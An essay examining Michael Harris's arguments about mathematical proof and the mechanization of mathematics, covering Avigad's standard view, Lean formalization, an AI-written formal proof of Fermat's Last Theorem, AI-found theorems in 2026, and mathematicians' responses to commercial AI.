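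The standard view has more in its favor than that suggests, and some of the evidence is in Harris's own slides. He quotes J. Horning, who wrote in 1977 that mathematics has more credibility than sociology or English literature because formal methods can generally settle its disputes without appeal to authority or intuition. The slides also include a dispute that discussion had failed to settle. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a "serious, unfixable gap" in a series of papers by Shinichi Mochizuki. One of Mochizuki's supporters replied that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Harris's picture of proof as dialogue gives no way to decide who is right. On the standard view, one side is right, even if it takes years to find out which.

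Avigad requires only that at least one formal proof exist, so the ten versions of Wiles's proof don't count against him either. In the column, Harris argues against a stronger claim, that a published proof approximates one ideal formal proof. He attributes this claim to mainstream philosophy, but it is not in the passage he quotes from Avigad.

Harris also objects that Avigad cites mainly philosophers to support a claim about mathematicians, and that the standard view is really a proposal about how people should understand mathematics. That may be so, but the proposal could still be good. Harris makes a stronger argument with an example from Buzzard. Lean rejects the intuitive argument from triangles that the derivative of sine is cosine. Harris guesses that this argument was the accepted proof for most of the eighteenth century, and he wants those who prefer the later proof to explain why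 it is better. They can answer that the triangle argument takes for granted what the length of an arc is, but this answer rests on a judgment about which definitions mathematics needs, which no formal proof supplies.

Harris's main reply is that mathematicians judge proofs in several ways. They admire a proof for its beauty, the understanding it gives, or its influence on later work. They also hope that it is valid, which he calls "almost always a routine matter", though Voevodsky's mistakes show that it isn't always. Harris complains that philosophers have almost nothing to say about the other judgments, yet in the same talk he quotes a long passage by the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes on what proofs are for, including explanation, discovery and communication.

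The two men disagree less than Harris's tone implies. Avigad's claim is about when a proof is correct, while Harris mostly asks what makes two arguments the same proof and what makes a proof worth having. Harris allows that the standard view may well be the only defensible one in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In that case, he says, "maybe epistemology is a dead end for mathematics". They still disagree about how much of mathematics a theory of correctness can explain.

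Avigad doesn't think that correctness is all formalization has to offer. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, gives the example of a theorem by Scholze and Dustin Clausen. Scholze was unsure of part of the proof, and in December 2020 he challenged Lean users to formalize it. Six months later they had verified the part he doubted. Scholze wrote that he had also learned "What actually makes the proof work!" Following their progress, he realized that the argument turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

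This is a key idea in Harris's sense, and the proof's author found it because others were formalizing his work. The software did not identify it, and Avigad concedes that spending enough time on any proof might have a similar effect. Still, the example shows that formal proofs and key ideas are less opposed than Harris suggests.

### From proofs to heuristics

In the 2021 talk, Harris answers colleagues who expect computers to replace mathematicians by saying that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics". He uses "heuristics" to mean ideas that suggest how to prove something else. He introduces the saying with "To quote myself", so it is older than the talk, but he doesn't name the source. He follows it directly with the passage about the ten mathematicians from the Quanta Magazine column, which doesn't contain the saying. The wording of the passage also differs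 slightly. Harris criticizes "the logicians' account of proof" in the talk and "the standard philosophical account of proof" in the column, so he may have been copying from a draft.

The thought behind the saying goes back at least to the 2007 interview, where he distinguished a paper's few ideas from its filler. A key idea that works on another problem is a heuristic, and the ten mathematicians in Princeton used Wiles's ideas as heuristics.

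Harris adds that heuristics lead to new rigorous proofs, which are "a necessary input" for further heuristics. So correctness matters even in his view. Trobaugh's false statement was useful to Thomason because Thomason already knew it was false.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Buzzard began formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with £1 million over five years from a British research council. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a complete formal proof. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of the company's Claude model wrote it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Lean's main library, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Its main argument covers prime exponents from 17 up, and earlier work by other formalizers covers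 the smaller ones.

Buzzard checked the code himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formal proof. He had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, most number theorists were 100% sure, and as far as he could tell the formal version followed the early literature and added nothing. Harris's column has held up well on this point, since the number theorists who showed no interest in a formal proof would have learned nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from it.

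Buzzard was still excited, because similar methods could check less settled work and expose results that authors assume as "known to the experts". For Langlands–Tunnell, the methods have gone a long way toward answering his question about the nuclear war. The formal proof includes the case of the theorem that Wiles needed, and the people at Anthropic wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, so Claude evidently did not need to ask the experts. This does not show that the original papers were complete, because Claude may have filled gaps in them. The general theorem has not yet been formally proved.

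Buzzard's own project continues. He had also promised to add modern number theory to Lean's library and to write an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Claude formalized. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. The broad strategy is the same, but many intermediate statements differ. The standard exposition defines a modular elliptic curve by geometric properties, such as the existence of a certain map to the curve. The Lean version requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting the curve's points modulo primes. Asher found no theorem in the code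 that connects the two definitions, and no mathematical error in the code or the papers. By Harris's standard, the Lean proof is an eleventh version of Wiles's proof.

The proof also needs a theorem of Barry Mazur, Harris's doctoral adviser, who published one relevant argument in 1977 and another in 1978. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that Claude had finished this part about five hours before it worked out which argument it had followed. After a remark from a human reviewer, it reread the finished statements and concluded that it had used the 1977 argument. Lean had accepted every line without that information, as Harris would have expected, but a machine then needed only a hint from a person to identify the argument. During the work, Claude had also marked certain theorems as milestones and kept a plain-language description of each statement. Lean's checker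 still treats all steps alike, but Claude did not, and in that respect it is very different from Harris's android.

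## Whether machines could replace mathematicians, and who would benefit

The android in Harris's 2012 essay finds proofs without noticing which idea makes them work. Some mathematicians expected a machine roughly like this to replace them. Harris began his January 2021 talk with the mathematician Reuben Hersh's recollection that Paul Cohen had "enraged" him forty years earlier by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians. Cohen set no date, but he was hard to ignore because he had won a Fields Medal for his work in logic.

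### Predictions from 1958 to 2020

In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, write music that critics admired, and discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. In *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, the slides for his autumn 2020 course, Harris also recalls a prize that the American Mathematical Society once administered for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer played a major role. The paper had to be good enough for one of the society's own prizes or even a Fields Medal, and the program had to contribute something like a new technique or an original definition. The sponsor eventually withdrew its support.

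By 2020 the forecasters allowed more time. Gowers thought computers would out-reason mathematicians by 2099, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, published that August. He expected a very short golden age first, in which people would do the fun parts and computers would do the boring parts. But in 2019 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist at Google, had predicted a superhuman mathematician by 2029, as Harris later recalled in an essay for Boston Review.

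Harris often had Buzzard in mind, though Buzzard's forecast was more careful. In a talk Harris quotes, Buzzard called software such as Lean "part of the inevitable future of mathematics". Buzzard (2020), in *When will computers prove theorems?*, explained his interest with an example. Barry Mazur, who had trained as a topologist, noticed an analogy between geometry and number theory, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew out of it. Buzzard asked how much further someone would see who understood all of pure mathematics at once. No person can understand all of it, but a computer might if mathematicians taught it enough.

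Harris expected that a computer would one day produce a proof of a conjecture people cared about, and might be unable to explain it to them. He expected computers to help mathematicians find and verify lemmas well before that. He thought this would change research, but he did not predict in the paper that it would make mathematicians unnecessary.

### Machine learning in 2020

Experiments at the time fell far short of any of these forecasts. Josef Urban's group in Prague trained a neural network on theorem-proving data, used it to generate new statements, and passed them to an automated theorem prover called E. The network produced more than 50,000 formulas, but tens of thousands were duplicates. Urban told Quanta Magazine that his group could not yet prove the more interesting formulas.

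Szegedy's group at Google trained a language model on known theorems and then had it generate and prove others. About 13% of its several thousand conjectures were both provable and new, though "new" meant only that the statement was not already in the database. "The sum of any even number and 3,846 is even" would pass that test in most libraries, even though it is uninteresting.

Still, both groups were trying to automate the choice of what to prove, which older theorem provers had left to people. Automating that choice matters more than any other part of mechanization to whether machines could replace mathematicians.

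### The Quanta interview

Harris appears in the Quanta article as a skeptic. He said by the time he had restated a question in a form the software could use, he would have solved it himself. He also said mathematicians had been arguing since the 1970s about whether the computer proof of the four-color theorem was a proof. Urquhart (2021) called the first remark ridiculous and objected to the second in *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*.

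The logician Urquhart was right about the four-color theorem, which Gonthier had formalized in 2005. Harris's remark about restating questions was reasonable for a number theorist in 2020. By Buzzard's own account, Lean's library still lacked the basic theory of how ideals factor into primes in number fields, so Harris would have had to formalize much of his subject before he could state his questions in Lean.

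The article closes with Harris's view that computers would not inevitably make human mathematicians obsolete, and with another quotation from him: "Even if computers understand, they don't understand in a human way." Harris was angry about that line. The only account of what happened is his own, in a blog post of about September 2020 and again in *Replies to my fan mail*. He had worried that the reporter, Stephen Ornes, would cast him as the token skeptic, so he agreed to be quoted only if the article included his sentence saying that pure mathematicians value their work for an understanding whose worth does not depend on "the logic of the market". Ornes agreed, and the sentence was in the last draft Harris saw. The magazine then cut it and used the line about human understanding, which Harris had spoken at a roundtable and now considered vacuous out of context.

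In the same blog post he criticized the sentence he had fought for, calling it "abusive and rather underhanded" because it defines pure mathematicians as people who live up to an impossible ideal. He still used it again in the course slides a few weeks later, where he added that mechanical mathematicians would probably disregard the value in question.

Filippo Nuccio, a Lean user, objected in August 2021 that Harris had no right to speak for all mathematicians. Harris agreed completely and pointed out that he had conceded this eleven months earlier. Some mathematicians certainly don't share his values. Zeilberger (2022), in *Doron Zeilberger's 182nd Opinion*, called mainstream "human-centrist" pure mathematics detrimental to the subject and listed Harris among the "pure-math-elitists".

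A more modest version of the sentence holds despite these objections. The price someone would pay for a theorem is a poor measure of how much it helps mathematicians understand, and many of them care more about the understanding. But this doesn't protect their jobs, because the people who pay for mathematics may want something else from it.

### Whose interest?

Harris taught the autumn 2020 course with the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak. In his slides, he complains that articles about AI and mathematics discuss whether it is good or bad and whether it will work, but omit the question that should come first, *cui bono* (who benefits).

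Harris ironically lists six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics: they are sentimental, mortal, fallible, political, easily bored and imprecise. A later slide, headed "Human mathematicians: good riddance!", quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained that in mathematics "the spirit of the Middle Ages is allowed to linger on". Harris asks why people are so ready to trust machines more than one another. Part of the answer is that humans make mistakes and get bored, as his list says, and these are good reasons to have a machine check a proof. They are much weaker reasons to hand over the research, and the irony works because it treats the two tasks as one.

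The slides then cover the history of calculation, mostly following the historian Lorraine Daston. Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's idea of the division of labor to produce huge tables of logarithms for the French state. (Harris dates this to the 1820s, but Prony's calculators worked in the 1790s.) A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group turned them into instructions, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the millions of additions and subtractions.

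The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and these gaps grow by 2 each time. The next gap is 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25, which a worker can find without knowing how to multiply. Logarithms are less regular, but the same method gives good approximations over a short stretch of the table.

Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do the workers' part and designed his Difference Engine to do it. In Daston's account, people regarded the work as mechanical before any machine did it. Prony marveled that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. When offices later combined people with calculating machines, managers split the work into small steps and gave each step to whichever was cheaper. Harris expects the mechanization of research to lower the standing of mathematicians in the same way, and he asks which level of the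 hierarchy today's "mathematicians of distinction" expect to occupy.

This is a good question to ask about Gowers's golden age, in which mathematicians keep the highest-level work and computers do the rest. The volunteers who faced cleaning up Math Inc.'s code for little credit have since had some experience of lower-level work. But Harris also gives the example of Naples in the 1830s, where traditional mathematicians complained that "cold algebraists" had reduced their science to mechanical calculation. Algebra did not make mathematicians superfluous, and hardly anyone now thinks of it as inhuman.

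Harris mostly points to the technology industry as the beneficiary. In the 2021 talk he imagines Google launching a rival to Lean, which began at Microsoft, with definitions that conflict with Lean's. Mathematicians would then be stuck with whichever system they had chosen. Lean is free and open source, so Microsoft could not simply charge them for using it. But they could still get stuck because, as Buzzard acknowledged, it is hard to move a proof automatically from one system to another.

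Harris had more direct evidence by 2022. In *Replies to my fan mail*, he mentions a colleague who shared his reservations about an AI collaboration but could not voice them because he or she had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. Harris heard the story indirectly and names nobody. If it is accurate, it shows a drawback of industry money that is unrelated to the quality of the software.

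### The argument of January 2021

Harris ends the 2021 talk with a summary of his case against predictions of replacement. Its main steps are these:

1. Mainstream philosophy of mathematics treats proof as the primary purpose of mathematics and a mathematician's proof as an approximation to an ideal formal proof.
2. Predictions that computers will "beat" or "replace" humans at mathematics make sense only on that view.
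3. There is no meaningful barrier between these predictions and predictions that computers will replace humans altogether.

The philosophy is more varied than this suggests. Avigad's standard view is about what makes a proof correct, and someone can accept it without thinking that proofs are the purpose of mathematics.

Harris's claim about "beating" mathematicians rightly starts from the fact that both sides in chess agree on what counts as winning. He asks what it would mean for a machine to beat humans at convincing, explaining or conversation, which philosophers list among the functions of proof. If there is no answer, a machine that proves more theorems than humans has beaten them only at that task.

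But someone can predict replacement without holding the view Harris describes. Gowers expected computers to get good at "the fun parts" as well, so he wasn't assuming that mathematics consists of checking inferences. Employers can also replace people with machines that lack some of their skills, as publishers did when they replaced technical typists with LaTeX. A university that cared only about its output of theorems could do the same with mathematicians, even if its idea of mathematics was mistaken.

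For the last step, Harris relies on a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson said it is conceivable that computers will someday replace humans in all aspects of mathematical research, but that by then they may also be able to replace them "at music and science journalism and everything else!" He was teasing the science journalist Horgan, who explains in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (2023) that Aaronson was chiding him for raising the specter of artificial mathematicians. In Silicon Reckoner's *Zeroth day* (2021), Harris acknowledges that Aaronson meant to express skepticism but thinks the remark can also be read as a prophecy.

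The remark supports Harris only if "all aspects" includes the explaining, teaching and arguing that mathematicians do. A machine that could do all of that might well be able to do most other intellectual work, but one that only proves theorems might be useless at everything else, as Deep Blue was at everything but chess. Harris adds that those who expect machines to replace humanity tend to find the prospect desirable. That may be true of some of them, but a person can expect this outcome and dread it.

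Harris instead sees mathematics as "a way of being human". He compares it to live-action role-playing and quotes John Ruskin, who thought the right question to ask about an ornament was whether the carver had enjoyed making it. On this view, a machine can't take a mathematician's place any more than it can go for a walk for someone. He rejects the more practical defense that society should keep people who can think mathematically in case of emergencies such as pandemics, because emergencies don't require much number theory.

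This is a good answer to why anyone would go on doing mathematics, but Harris knew that it doesn't explain why anyone should be paid for it. In *Zeroth day*, he writes that unless mathematicians can find an alternative to conventional measures of utility, "the forces that make decisions" will declare his vocation obsolete. He refuses to rule out that mathematics will shrink from a profession to a pastime.

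### Luddites and the word "mechanization"

Buzzard, whom Harris calls a friend, wrote on the blog, "I think you're being a luddite!" In the talk, Harris protests that this treats theorems like textiles. He gave a longer reply in Silicon Reckoner's *Luddites are misunderstood*. He prefers the historian E. P. Thompson's account, in which the Luddites were skilled workers defending long-established rights, with wide public support, against a few large employers. In the popular story, they were deluded weavers who smashed machines to stop progress.

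The two replies are hard to reconcile, because if theorems are nothing like textiles, mathematicians have little to learn from the Luddites' struggle. The longer reply is better because it shifts the argument from the machines to who makes the decisions. At a panel discussion on AI in New York, Harris had asked why a handful of corporations should decide such grave matters without democratic oversight. A historian on the panel answered by citing Gandhi's campaign for handloom weaving, which he called noble but futile. Harris objects to the assumption that resistance must fail again, which Horgan also makes when he writes that mathematicians' wishes are "moot".

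An anonymous reader raised a different objection on the Helix Center's page for the 2019 roundtable. The reader wrote that describing the role of computers as "mechanization" naturally leads to discussing a threat to the humanism of mathematics, but that computers could also help people understand mathematics. For example, software could show how two textbooks match when they develop the same theory in different ways and with different notation, which students now have to work out alone.

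The complaint is fair, because Harris's term groups together checking, finding and choosing mathematics but leaves out tools that explain it, even though he cares most about explanation. He is right, though, that most of the money has gone into what the term covers.

### The theorems of 2026

Buzzard told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that mathematicians would not "buy into this stuff" until computers solved a hard problem on their own. He said computers had never done so, though they have since.

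One example is "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", an October 2026 paper by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Well-known methods need about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The paper refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. According to a note Vassilevska Williams published the same month, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

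For a million numbers, the smaller exponent by itself saves only about 1% of the steps. The result matters because researchers used the hypothesis, a standard one, to argue that other problems were hard too. Here the machine found the argument and people made it clearer, nearly the reverse of Prony's arrangement. This division of labor may not last, since nothing in the example shows that a machine could not have simplified the argument too.

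Results like this show that Harris's remark that he would solve a problem before he could restate it for a machine is out of date. The question about three numbers can be stated in one sentence, but people had not answered it. Cohen was right that computers would write proofs, though they have not replaced mathematicians.

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists responded to such results in a declaration of 11 September 2026, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the companies' push to solve famous ones as a benchmark harms mathematics. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Harris had been saying much the same since before 2020, and coming from 25 Fields medalists, the view is hard to dismiss as that of a token skeptic. The declaration also supports his claim in *Zeroth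 day* that mechanization changes the goals of mathematics and doesn't just serve them better or worse. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, likewise expects machines to change what mathematics is, and thinks mathematicians must renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for mathematical work to humans. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, its supporters wanted to affirm that the field flourishes independently of "the imperatives of the commercial AI market". The sentence that Quanta cut in 2020 made much the same point. Nuccio's criticism of that sentence does not apply to the declaration, because people who sign a statement speak for themselves.

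Harris kept the main elements of his position in "Knowledge Collapse", his June 2026 essay in Boston Review. He writes that mathematicians still seek understanding, and that the technology industry has no commercial use for it. He describes mathematical research as one of the last examples of "unalienated labor", work that people do because they like it and that remains their own. He also still asks about money, and estimates that the market value of AI companies and laboratories working on mathematics would pay for 200 doctoral students a year for 500 years. American universities had lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics to budget cuts that year.
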